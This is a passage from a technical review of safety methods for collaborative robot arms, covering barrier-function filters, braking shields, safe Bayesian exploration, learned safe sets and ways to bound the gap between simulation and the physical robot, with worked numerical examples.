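Better perception would help only a little. In the test where the hazard moved furthest from its starting point, the arm disturbed it in 46.0% of episodes without the filter and in 22.4% with it. Giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion lowered the rate to 18.4%, so most of the remaining collisions had other causes. For example, the elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids, and the filter only approximates how each link will move.

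The simulated hazards moved at 5 centimetres per second. The ellipsoid was updated every quarter of a second, in which time such a hazard moves 1.25 centimetres and a hand at 1.6 metres per second moves 40 centimetres. The barrier condition also has no term for the hazard's velocity. On the real arm, somebody carried the hazard by hand, but the filter had an ellipsoid only for the object, not for the hand. The results are good evidence about protecting a bottle from a slow collision but provide little evidence about protecting a worker.

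The system that Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) describe in *VLPSA* is closer to the situation at the bench. It maps occupied space using cameras and laser scanners, then solves Poisson's equation to calculate a barrier function h that is zero on every mapped surface and positive in the free space between. The same equation describes the shape of a stretched membrane under a load. The filter enforces the barrier condition at several hundred points on the robot and whatever it is holding. To cover the gaps between these points, the software enlarges every obstacle by the spacing of the points.

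Wilkinson and colleagues prove that the whole robot and the held object avoid collisions if the map contains every obstacle at its full size, the object does not shift beyond an allowed margin in the gripper, and the arm follows its speed commands closely enough. In 1,600 simulated episodes with stationary obstacles, the share without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, and task success rose from 49.1% to 55.5%. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the collisions in the remaining 8.8% to cases where these conditions did not hold, because the cameras never saw an obstacle, the object slipped in the gripper, or contacts in the simulator disturbed the arm's tracking.

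In one group of tasks, however, task success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because the policy kept reaching for objects that the filter blocked it from touching. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that a filter can push a policy away from the behaviour in its demonstrations.

In one continuous trial with a real Franka arm, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. The barrier function h stayed positive throughout, and the arm completed its task twice. This single demonstration does not establish a failure rate. The system recalculates h 40 times a second, and a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 4 centimetres between updates. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding a fast enough obstacle would require the arm to move faster than it can.

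A robot arm has to touch the object it is picking up, so the filter must not treat that object as an obstacle. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that one small part of the policy's network reliably shows which object the policy is moving the arm toward, and they treat everything else as an obstacle. In simulated scenes with a moving obstacle, the average collision rate was 76% without a filter, 71% with a filter that kept using the obstacle's starting position, and 27% with one that updated the positions at every step. The filter covers only the gripper, and Park and colleagues describe its h as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate.

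Exempting the target from the filter is risky near people. In Park and colleagues' method, the untrusted policy determines what the filter ignores, which breaks the no-bypass condition of Wan and colleagues. Wilkinson and colleagues use a separate object detector, but their software removes everything in a box around the target from the map. If the worker at the bench is holding the part the arm is about to take, their fingers could be inside that box, and the filter would no longer protect them.

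### When no command passes

Suppose the gripper is between the worker's hand and the fixture, 5 centimetres from the boundary of each, and the hand approaches at 0.5 metres per second. With α = 4, the constraint for the hand requires the gripper to retreat at 0.3 metres per second or more, but the constraint for the fixture allows at most 0.2 metres per second in that direction. No command satisfies both, so the quadratic program has no solution.

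The response depends on the software. Agarwal's filter logs the problem and executes the policy's original command, so the robot has no protection when the situation is most difficult. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop, which is a much better default for an arm beside a worker.

Another option is to relax the constraints and penalise each violation. With equal penalties, the gripper in the example would retreat at 0.25 metres per second and violate both constraints by 0.05. Lee and colleagues warn that relaxing constraints may no longer guarantee safety. Their humanoid never needed this, because its upper body has enough joints to satisfy every constraint without it.

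Equal penalties also make little sense when one constraint protects a hand and the other a steel fixture. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026) solves the constraints in order of priority. Giving the hand's constraint priority would make the gripper retreat at the full 0.3 metres per second and risk hitting the fixture. The experiments used a real Franka arm, but with a computed force in place of a person pushing on it.

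A barrier filter can allow a speed from which the motors cannot brake in time. With α = 10, the barrier condition lets the gripper approach at 1 metre per second from 10 centimetres away, but the example arm needs 15 centimetres to brake from that speed, so it would reach the boundary at about 0.58 metres per second even though every command up to that point had passed the filter. In *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions*, Lawan, Han and colleagues (2026) treat the torque limits as soft constraints, with a penalty that recovers a solution within the limits where one exists. In simulation, a seven-joint arm stayed safe despite large model errors and outside forces. If no such solution exists, the commanded torque exceeds what a real motor can deliver, and the proof no longer applies.

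It is safer to include braking in h from the start. For a gripper that can brake at a rate a, take

h = s − v²/(2a)

While the arm brakes fully, s and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so ḣ is zero and the barrier condition holds. The filter can therefore always fall back on full braking. This fallback is the failsafe trajectory of the braking-based check, written as a barrier function.

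For a whole arm among several objects, no such formula is available. Knoedler and colleagues instead simulate a *backup controller*, such as one that brakes or retracts the arm, and take h from the worst moment of the simulated manoeuvre. As h falls towards zero, their filter blends more and more of the backup command into the arm's motion:

u = β × u* + (1 − β) × ub, with β = 1 − exp(−ξh)

Here u* is the solution of an approximate quadratic program, ub is the backup command, and ξ sets how early the blending begins. At the boundary, β is zero, so the arm follows only the backup controller.

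In 50 simulated trials in which a robot arm pushed a box, the filter kept the box from toppling 92% of the time, with the box's mass known only to be between 1.3 and 1.7 kilograms. The proof is narrower than these trials, because it covers only a system without disturbances, at discrete time steps, and as far ahead as the simulation runs. For the arm to be safe beyond that point, the backup manoeuvre has to end in a state where the arm can remain, which at the bench means stopped without clamping anyone.

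## Learning and exploration inside the envelope

The arm at the bench can learn how to do its task, or it can learn how large its safety envelope may be. When it learns the task, engineers don't trust the learner and keep the arm inside a fixed envelope, so a mistake normally only wastes time. When it learns the envelope, the arm might estimate from its own data that it can safely pass closer to the fixture. If that estimate is wrong, the safety check is wrong too, and there may be nothing else to protect the worker.

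### A learner behind a shield

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) applies a braking-based check like the one in SARA shield to a simulated robot arm. The arm uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward.

Every 200 milliseconds, the learner outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each of the arm's six joints. The software multiplies each number by 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) and adds the result to the joint's current angle to set its goal angle. A planner then plans the motion to that goal. The shield checks the motion every 4 milliseconds, up to 50 times per action, and brakes the arm whenever a check fails.

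The learner loses one point per action until it reaches its final goal. It trains on the action it chose and what happened next, even if the shield stopped the arm halfway, so it treats the shield's effects as part of how the world behaves.

The simulated person followed a recording of someone walking up to a table and using a wrench, with small random changes in position and starting time. In one experiment the goals were random, and in the other the person blocked the shortest route.

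| Outcome | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals: moving arm hit the person | About 20% of episodes | Never |
| Random goals: goal reached by the end of training | About 65% | About 65% |
| Route blocked: moving arm hit the person | Nearly every episode at first, later about 25% | Never |
| Route blocked: learned to reach the goal | No | Yes |

With random goals, the unshielded arm learned slightly faster. The shield helped when the person was in the way, because a collision ended the episode and the unshielded arm rarely explored the space beyond the person. The reward may also have contributed, since an arm that hit the person after ten actions lost 10 points, while one that spent 100 actions looking for a way around lost 100. But Thumm and Althoff also tried a large penalty for collisions, without success, so the reward is probably not the whole explanation.

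The absence of collisions is mainly evidence that the software works. The proof already rules out collisions if nobody moves faster than 2.0 metres per second and the arm follows its path exactly. The experiment also used only one recording of a person. A policy trained this way may depend on the shield. With the shield in place, steering at the worker only slows the policy down, so without the shield it might hit people more often than a policy trained without one.

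### When a filter pushes a policy off course

Many robot policies learn from human demonstrations, in which no safety filter intervened. When a filter later changes the arm's path, the arm may end up in a situation that none of the demonstrations covered, and the policy may respond badly.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* measures this effect on a real Franka arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always on the direct path. The experiments used two vision-language-action policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, each with 200 demonstrations per task. The table shows how often each policy completed the task in 20 runs.

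| Demonstrations and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths, no filter | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Direct paths, filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around obstacles, filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The arm hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in none of the 240 runs with it, but with the filter π0.5 completed almost none of its tasks. GR00T was less affected, so how much the filter reduces task completion depends on the policy.

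Replacing 150 of the 200 direct demonstrations with more varied ones, such as curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right, solved the problem even when the demonstrations contained no obstacles. The benefit of variety also carried over between tasks. When half of the drawer policy's demonstrations came from the sponge task and showed ways around obstacles, the policy's success rate rose from 5% to 65%.

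A short proof supports the idea. Let p₀ describe how often each state occurs in the direct demonstrations, pν how often it occurs in the varied ones, and pS how often it occurs when the filter is running. If pν is closer to pS than p₀ is, then so is every mixture

(1 − β) × p₀ + β × pν

where β is the share of varied demonstrations. The weak point is that the proof treats pS as fixed. A retrained policy behaves differently, so the filter will push it into different states. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

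Training on varied demonstrations did not remove the need for the filter. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of sponge runs after training on varied paths and 65% after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

The results show how to keep a filtered policy useful, but they don't show how to keep a worker safe, because the obstacles stood still and the filter guarded only the gripper. At the bench, the worker could demonstrate each handover along several routes. A shield that only brakes causes less of this problem because the arm stays on the policy's path, but the arm must wait as long as a hand is in the way.

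### Bounding an unknown function from data

Letting the envelope grow with experience requires a bound on something that nobody has measured everywhere. Let f(x) be the unexplained push on the gripper in state x. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that turns a set of measurements into an estimate μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every state, including states the arm has never visited. The uncertainty is small near the measurements and grows further away. The guarantee has the form

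|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β × σ(x) for every x, with probability at least 1 − δ

If the controller cancels the estimated push μ, the remaining disturbance is at most βσ, which replaces W. In the one-direction example, if new data reduce βσ from 0.3 to 0.1 metres per second, the tube narrows from 3 centimetres to 1 centimetre on each side.

The model starts from a *kernel* k(x, x′), which expresses how similar f should be at two points. A common choice is exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the distance over which f changes noticeably. From measurements y with an assumed noise variance s², it computes

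μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K holds the kernel values between all pairs of measured points, and k(x) those between x and each measured point.

The difficult part is β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a bound that can be written as

β = B + (R/s) × √(ln det(I + K/s²) − 2 ln δ)

where R limits the size of the noise and B is an upper limit on the *norm* of f. For a function built up from kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), the norm is given by

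‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The norm is large if f is large or changes abruptly, so the guarantee covers only functions whose norm someone has bounded in advance.

### Trying only what is safe in the worst case

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, use such bounds to decide what to try next. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, chooses the settings for a whole trial and does not control the arm from moment to moment. At the bench, x could be the speed of a handover and f(x) the smallest clearance between arm and fixture during it, which must stay above a threshold h. The engineer supplies at least one setting known to be safe, and a limit L on how steeply f can change. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

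1. It computes the lowest and highest plausible clearance for each setting.
2. It adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if, for some setting x already there, the lowest plausible clearance minus L × |x − x′| is still at least h.
3. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, it tries the one it is least certain about.
4. It updates the model with the result.

Suppose the clearance at 0.20 metres per second is at least 3 centimetres, the threshold is 1 centimetre, and the clearance changes by at most 2 centimetres for every 0.1 metres per second change in speed. Speeds up to 0.30 metres per second are safe to try. If a trial at 0.30 shows a clearance of at least 2 centimetres, the safe set grows to include speeds up to 0.35 metres per second.

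Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the algorithm comes close to the best setting it can safely reach. But it can't cross a range of unsafe settings to reach safe ones on the other side. If the arm vibrates dangerously at 0.40 metres per second, the algorithm may never learn that 0.60 is safe.

The first tests used artificial functions, film ratings and recorded muscle responses of rats with spinal injuries. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) then applied a modified version to drones, and *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the method to several safety constraints at once.

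### Why the data cannot supply the smoothness constant

A norm bound B taken from the fitted curve tends to be too low, because that curve is about the smoothest one that agrees with the data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) makes this point and notes that safety requires an overestimate.

Suppose that the clearance is exactly 1 centimetre at both 0.20 and 0.30 metres per second, and that ℓ is 0.1. The fitted curve has a norm of about 1.12. At 0.25 metres per second, it gives an estimate of 1.10 centimetres with σ = 0.17. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that β equals B when there is no measurement noise. Setting B = 1.12 therefore gives a clearance of at least 0.9 centimetres. But a different curve, with a norm of about 9.2, passes through the same two points and drops to −0.5 centimetres between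 them, which means a collision. An arm that resonates at 0.25 metres per second could behave like this, and the two measurements don't rule it out. The only way to find out from data is to run the arm at that speed, which could cause a collision.

According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they knew of had avoided the problem by setting β to a convenient number, often between 2 and 4. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function and counted the runs that included an unsafe trial.

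| Choice of β | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with too low a norm (2.5) | 1,338 |
| Formula with the true norm | 0 |

The formula is reliable when B, the assumed bound on the function's norm, is right, but the researchers knew the true norm only because they had built the function themselves. They know of no way to derive B from realistic knowledge about a machine. A very large B does not solve this, because the safe set may then never grow.

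They propose relying only on the slope limit L and a bound E on the measurement noise. After measuring y at x, a new setting x′ is safe if

y − E − L × |x − x′| ≥ h

The Gaussian process still suggests what to try, but a bad suggestion can no longer cause harm. In the experiments, the Lipschitz constant L was calculated from the true function, which is unknown for a real arm. Estimating L from trials is circular, because those trials would have to be safe, and choosing safe trials requires L.

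The advantage of L is that it can sometimes be calculated from physics. An arm that brakes at a rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before stopping, so each small increase in speed lengthens the stopping distance by v/a times that increase. If the example arm always brakes at 3.33 metres per second squared or more, then at speeds below 1 metre per second this slope is at most 0.3, or 3 centimetres for every extra 0.1 metres per second. The bound depends on the braking rate, which an engineer can test separately. There is no such simple formula for the clearance during a handover.

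Other papers try to estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* adds a safety proof for an algorithm of this kind. Such a proof needs some other assumption in place of a known norm, because functions of almost any norm can fit a finite set of measurements.

### Safe sets learned by a network

Lunardi and colleagues learn the safe set itself. For random poses of a Unitree Z1 arm and random directions of motion, an optimiser finds the highest joint speed from which the arm can still stop within 45 time steps without breaking a limit or hitting an obstacle. A neural network φ learns to predict this speed, and the controller treats a state as safe if

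joint speed ≤ (1 − α) × φ

where α is a safety margin. If the network predicts 2 radians per second and α is 20%, the arm may move at 1.6. Generating 600,000 examples for four joints took about 10 hours on a 32-core computer. A set for five joints, with 1.2 million examples and a different obstacle, took about 72.

The learned set is not quite invariant. For the four-joint set, 0.91% of 100,000 states near the edge failed the invariance test. Lunardi and colleagues therefore prove results for looser kinds of set, which the arm may leave for a few steps as long as it can return. Only 0.02% of states failed the loosest condition for the four-joint set, and 0.071% failed it for the five-joint set.

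The controllers require each plan to pass through the learned set at some point. If the controller finds no new plan, the arm follows the old one to that point and then makes an emergency stop that the software computes on the way.

In 400 simulated tasks, a controller without any condition on where its plans end failed almost 70% of the time with the shortest plans. The best controller with a learned set failed less than 2% of the time when plans were longer and α was above 30%. A controller whose plans always ended at a standstill never failed, but its combined measure of distance from the target and effort was over 30% above the optimum, compared with 15 to 18% for the controllers with learned sets.

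In a test on a real six-joint arm, one controller followed a box in a person's hand at a distance of 15 centimetres without violating any constraints. The constraints covered the arm's joints and fixed obstacles, but not the person. Because of friction in the joints, the controller used its own predictions instead of the arm's measured position.

The stopping guarantee holds up best when the robot learns. It doesn't need an invariant set, but it requires that the arm can stop from every state in the learned set, that the software computes the stop in time, and that the model is exact. In simulation, the computation missed its 5 millisecond deadline in one of 423 cases. Nobody has proved that the network never overestimates a safe speed, and the software did not strictly enforce the learned limit because doing so caused many needless stops.

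A similar difficulty arises in *Learning to Nudge* (Jin, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), which uses a learned barrier function to let a simulated robot push through crowded objects without tipping them over. The guarantee holds if errors in the learned model never change the barrier value by more than a set margin. Multiplying the barrier function's steepest slope by the largest model error gives a sufficient margin, but someone has to establish both quantities for states outside the training data.

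For an arm beside a worker, it would be safer to compute and check the stop before each new piece of motion, as SARA shield does. The network would then only suggest promising motions, and an overestimate would waste time rather than endanger the worker.

### Changing the model while the arm is moving

Suppose the arm is carrying out a plan that clears the fixture by 1.5 centimetres. The software approved the plan with W = 0.1 metres per second, which gives a tube of 1 centimetre. New data then show that W is 0.2. The tube should have been 2 centimetres, so neither the plan nor its reserve stop is certain to be safe.

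The software can retest the reserve stop with the new bound and look for another stop if that one fails the test. But there may not be a safe one, because the arm got into this position by relying on a false bound. To prevent this, the software has to start with a bound wide enough to be true and use data only to narrow it. Any motion that was safe with the wider tube is also safe with the narrower one, so narrowing the bound can't invalidate a plan under way.

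After each trial, SafeOpt keeps only the overlap between the old range of plausible values and the new one, so the range never widens and a setting once approved stays approved. The drawback is that a mistake also becomes permanent. If the old range for the clearance is 3.0 to 3.4 centimetres and the new one is 2.2 to 2.8, they don't overlap, so at least one must be wrong and the arm should stop exploring.

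Before switching to a new tracking controller, the software should also check that the measured error already fits the new tube. Suppose an update raises λ from 10 to 30 per second while the gripper holds a heavy part, which narrows the tube from 3 centimetres to 1. If the gripper is 2.5 centimetres off its path at that moment, it starts outside the new tube.

Thumm and Althoff's rule for plans is to keep the last verified stop until a new one passes verification. The same rule can apply to models. The software should keep each verified stop together with the model and controller it used to check that stop, and replace all three at once. The simplest way to do this is to install updates while the arm is still and nobody is touching it. A worker's correction to the task doesn't require this procedure, because it changes only the untrusted controller.

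### Whether an arm needs to explore near people

Thumm and Althoff's learner began with 5,000 random actions. At 200 milliseconds each, these would take up to 17 minutes on a real arm, and the full training of up to 600,000 actions would take up to 33 hours, so there is no good reason to train the robot beside a worker.

Most of what the arm needs to learn about itself, such as its friction, its braking and the effect of a heavy part, does not involve people, so the arm can learn it in an empty cell, where it can also learn faster. Fiedler and colleagues point out that if crashes do no damage, accepting a few allows bolder exploration and leads to better results. SafeOpt is meant for cases where even one failure is unacceptable.

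Simulation is safer still, but it is weakest where contact matters. Zhang and colleagues report that realistic data on failures and near misses during contact are scarce. Tests with a dummy hand in an empty cell could provide some of that data.

The arm can learn only from people where they like to receive a part and how they react when it slows down. To learn this, it has to vary its behaviour near them, but it can do so inside a fixed envelope, for example by offering the part a little higher or later. It does not need to experiment to learn how hard it may touch a hand or how late it may brake. After correcting the arm, a worker could also step out of reach while it makes its first new attempt.

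## Measuring the gap between the model and the physical robot

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a model's or simulator's predictions and the machine's behaviour. The tubes and margins described so far protect the worker only if the disturbance bound W covers this gap for the physical arm. Engineers can work out W from recordings of the arm practising in an empty cell.

### Widening the model until every recording fits

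Take the one-direction model again, in which the controller corrects errors at a rate λ of 10 per second. If the gripper starts on its path, then after a time t it can be off its plan by at most

(W/λ) × (1 − exp(−λt))

Suppose an engineer records two runs. In the first, the gripper is 4 millimetres off after 0.1 seconds, which fits the model only if W is at least 0.063 metres per second. In the second, it is 12 millimetres off after half a second, which requires W to be at least 0.121. The earlier value of 0.1 is therefore too small for this arm. With W = 0.121, the model fits both recordings, and the tube extends 1.2 centimetres to each side.

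The widened model now has *reachset conformance* with the recordings, which means that every measured output lies within the model's reachable set for that moment:

yₘ(t) ∈ Rₘ(t) for every recorded run m and every time t

On a real arm, a deviation of 4 millimetres could come from a push on a joint, an error in the position sensor, or both. In 2021, Liu and colleagues showed how to choose between such explanations for linear models by finding the smallest reachable sets that still contain all the data. This search is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

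One test of this method used a six-joint Schunk arm, 33 minutes of recorded motion and six models of differing detail. The simplest models left out the delay in the control loop and the software that estimates joint speeds. These models needed an unexplained acceleration of up to 2.2 radians per second squared to account for the first joint's recordings, while the most detailed model needed only 0.76. Improving a model before widening it therefore reduces how much widening it needs.

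The arm moves differently once it touches something, which complicates the fit. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, fit separate disturbance sets for free motion, contact and the switches between them. They recorded two three-joint robots hitting a rigid surface at seven speeds from 0.1 to 0.25 metres per second, five times at each speed. At the bench, a model fitted to rigid impacts like these would describe the gripper hitting the steel fixture better than it would describe the gripper hitting a hand, which is softer and differs from person to person.

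### What carries over to the real arm

A collision check requires the model's reachable set to contain every position the real arm can reach. Recordings can't prove that it does. If every recorded run involved a part lighter than 1 kilogram, for example, the fitted W may be far too small for a 3-kilogram part.

When Liu and colleagues used their fitted models to design new controllers, the models without delay led to controllers that corrected errors too strongly, and the real robot became unstable. For the first joint, one of these models gave a natural frequency (a measure of how strongly the controller corrects) about five times as high as the most detailed model did. Both models had fitted all the recordings, but the recordings came from a robot with a gentler controller, so they contained no sign of the instability.

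Reachset conformance does not guarantee that a controller that is stable on the model will be stable on the robot. Liu and colleagues recommend fitting the model to recorded data, designing a controller, running the robot with it and checking whether the new recordings are still consistent with the model. If they are not, engineers add the new recordings to the data and repeat the process. With the most detailed model, the new recordings were consistent at the first attempt.

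Some safety rules link different moments of one run, such as "whenever the gripper comes within 5 centimetres of a hand, it stops within 0.3 seconds". Reachset conformance is too weak for these rules. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) shows why with a resting pendulum that gets a single small displacement to the left or right. At each of the next two moments, the reachable set includes both sides. Checking each moment separately would therefore accept a pendulum that is on the left and then on the right, which the model can't produce.

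They distinguish three kinds of conformance.

| Relation | What the model must reproduce | What then carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Each measured output, separately for each moment | Which outputs the robot can never reach |
| Trace conformance | The whole sequence of outputs in one run | Also rules that link outputs at different moments |
| Simulation conformance | The whole sequence of states and outputs | Also rules about internal states, such as joint speeds |

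The stricter relations can make the reachable sets larger. For a simulated drone, the sets were 1.67 times as large in each direction under simulation conformance as under reachset conformance. Trace conformance made them only about 1% larger than reachset conformance did, so trace conformance seems worth having whenever the software can use it.

### How many trials are enough

Engineers can also measure the gap directly. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) put the robot in a random state, give it a random command and compare its next position with the model's prediction. After N independent trials, they take the largest discrepancy as the bound.

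To see what this bound is worth, consider the discrepancy that a new trial exceeds with probability ε. The largest of the N measurements falls short of this value only if all N of them do, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^N. So with confidence

1 − (1 − ε)^N

a new trial stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − ε. As with conformal prediction, the distribution of the discrepancies doesn't matter, but the new trial has to come from the same source as the old ones.

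| Allowed chance ε of exceeding the bound | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 138,149 |

Higher confidence requires relatively few extra trials. Reducing the chance of an unlucky set of trials from 1 in 20 to 1 in a million takes less than five times as many trials, whereas making ε ten times smaller always takes about ten times as many.

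Akella and colleagues tested the method on a four-legged robot and on the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech. They modelled both as a point that drives forwards and turns. For the wheeled robots, 600 trials gave a bound that should cover 99.5% of new trials, with 95% confidence. In a larger set of 2,400 trials, it covered more than 99.5%. But the bound was very loose, at nearly twice the largest movement the model predicts for one step (in units that mix metres and radians). For the four-legged robot, they had only 100 trials, which support a bound covering 97% of new trials.

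They then chose controllers in simulation, adding a random disturbance within the bound at every step, and ran them on the real robots. All 40 runs with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged robot succeeded. Ten successes are weak evidence, since a robot that fails in a quarter of its runs would succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

The argument from simulation to hardware also has a gap, because the trials bound only the size of the discrepancy, while the simulated tests assume that it points in a new random direction at every step. The result is therefore too optimistic for a robot that drifts the same way at every step, for instance because of a worn wheel. Tubes estimated by random simulation have the same problem.

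### From one step to a whole minute

The bound of Akella and colleagues applies to one step at a time. Suppose the arm at the bench takes ten steps a second and each step has a 1% chance of exceeding the bound. A minute contains 600 steps, so if they are independent, the chance that the bound holds throughout is

0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0024

or about 0.2%. The engineer may have run 1,375 trials and have a confidence of 99.9999%, and the arm will still almost certainly exceed the bound within a minute.

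Real steps are not independent. If a heavy part causes the discrepancy, many steps in a row will exceed the bound, while in other minutes none may exceed it. Without knowing how the failures cluster, the engineer can only say that the chance of a minute with no failures is between 0 and 99%.

If each step counts as one trial, reducing the chance that the discrepancy exceeds the bound at any point in a minute to 1% would take about 825,000 trials, and the steps would still have to be independent. Treating a whole minute as one trial, and recording the largest one-step discrepancy in it, requires far fewer trials. With this method, 1,375 trials, or 23 hours of motion, give a bound that holds throughout a new minute with a probability of at least 99%. The steps within a minute may depend on each other in any way, but the minutes must be independent of each other and typical of later work. Even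 this bound would probably fail at some point during an eight-hour shift of 480 minutes.

When the robot briefly exceeds the bound, the gripper moves only slightly outside its tube, as the one-direction example showed, and won't necessarily hit the worker. But the proof no longer applies at that moment, so an engineer who wants a worst-case guarantee has to add a margin to the largest measured value, and can't determine from the data how large that margin should be.

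### Coverage for models with several uncertain quantities

Most models have more than one number to fit. Lützow and colleagues fit d numbers at once, such as the largest torque error, the largest push on the arm and the largest sensor error. With n independent recorded runs, the fitted model covers at least a share 1 − ε of new runs with a confidence of at least

1 − Σ C(n, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

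where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. For d = 1, this is the formula of Akella and colleagues. For d = 7, a 1% miss rate with 99.9999% confidence takes about 2,700 runs instead of 1,375. Engineers with little data should therefore keep the number of adjustable quantities small.

The model covers a run only if it accounts for every step, so the guarantee applies to whole runs of the recorded length. The method also handles nonlinear models by using a linear approximation and widening the model further to compensate for the approximation error. In tests on a simulated drone with large disturbances, about 96% of new runs had simulation conformance with this correction, compared with about 70% without it.

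Lützow and colleagues also used measurements from a KUKA KR300, a large six-joint industrial robot. Each run was a half-second window with five steps. Fitting seven numbers to 200 windows guarantees average coverage of about 97%, and the reachable sets contained about 98% of new windows. For a single fit to 200 windows, the formula gives coverage of at least 93% with 99% confidence.

Theory and measurement agree well here, but 98% coverage is low for an arm near people. A minute contains 120 half-second windows, so the robot would leave its predicted sets in two or three of them. The new windows also came from the same 34 trajectories as the old ones, so the result is weak evidence about performance on a new task. Finally, Lützow and colleagues smoothed the signals beforehand, so the guarantee doesn't cover a short jolt that the smoothing removes, even though a worker might feel it.

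Friction also caused difficulty because it changes abruptly when a joint is almost at rest. For some of the robot models, the estimated error of the linear approximation then grew without limit over several steps. This matters for a safety envelope because every stop ends with the joints almost at rest.

The formula also depends on counting only independent runs. Liu and colleagues obtained 497,880 test cases per joint from their 33 minutes of data by starting a new case at every 4-millisecond sample. That is a sensible way to use all the data for a fit. But neighbouring cases share nearly all their measurements, so entering that number in the formula would greatly overstate the evidence. (They don't do this.)

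Another approach is to set some runs aside and use them to scale the fitted sets, as in the conformal methods for predicting people. Lützow and colleagues compared their reachset model with two versions of this approach in the drone simulation, using 200 runs each time. Their model covered at least 90% of new runs in all 50 repetitions. The other two fell below 90% in up to 12 and up to 16 repetitions, probably because the final scaling used only a small part of the data.

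### A gap that depends on what the robot is doing

A single bound for all situations has to cover the worst of them, so it gives up the narrower tubes that are possible during slow motion. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, look for a function γ of the state x and command u such that

|E[f̂(x, u, w)] − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

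where f is the simple model's prediction, f̂ is the outcome in a detailed simulator, and E denotes the average over the simulator's random effects w, such as sensor noise.

The researchers tested the new gap function on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. They ran two controllers 1,000 times each from the same starting point. The controller based on their earlier method, which treated the simulator as deterministic, collided in 44 runs, while the one based on the new gap function collided in none. If the runs were independent, no collisions in 1,000 runs means the new controller's collision rate from that point is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

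The theorem's guarantee covers only the average outcome, so it is weaker than this result might suggest. Suppose half of the arm's runs pass 3 centimetres closer to the fixture than planned and the other half pass 3 centimetres farther away. The average path matches the planned path, but if the fixture is 2 centimetres from the planned path, half of the runs hit it. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave guarantees for individual trajectories to future work.

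They state a probability of 95.95% that the guarantee holds, which does not follow from the values they print. The calculation uses Chebyshev's inequality. If M is an upper limit on the variance, the average of n samples is off by more than δ with a probability of at most

M / (δ² × n)

For each of the two position coordinates, the paper gives M = 0.007, δ = 0.01 and n = 1,000. These values produce a term of 7%, but the paper prints 0.28%. Each coordinate also has a second term of 14%, so the two coordinates together contribute 42%. The robot's heading adds about 1%. Subtracting the total from 100% leaves a guarantee of about 57%.

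A misprint may be responsible. A tolerance of δ = 0.05 would give the printed 0.28%, but the printed gap function satisfies its own constraints only if δ is no more than about 0.01. The printed bound also allows the simulator to differ from the model by about 11 centimetres in one step of 0.01 seconds, although the robot can move at most 1 centimetre in that time. No controller could guarantee reaching a target against a disturbance that large, so the experiment presumably used other values.

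More fundamentally, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of error for one combination of state and command, but the proof applies that limit to all sampled combinations at once. At the stated spacing, covering the robot's states takes at least 4.9 million samples, each with 441 possible commands, or more than two billion combinations. Even if each had only a 0.28% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be close to 100%. Without a further argument, neither 95.95% nor 57% is a valid guarantee for the whole function, so the 1,000 collision-free runs are better evidence than the theorem.

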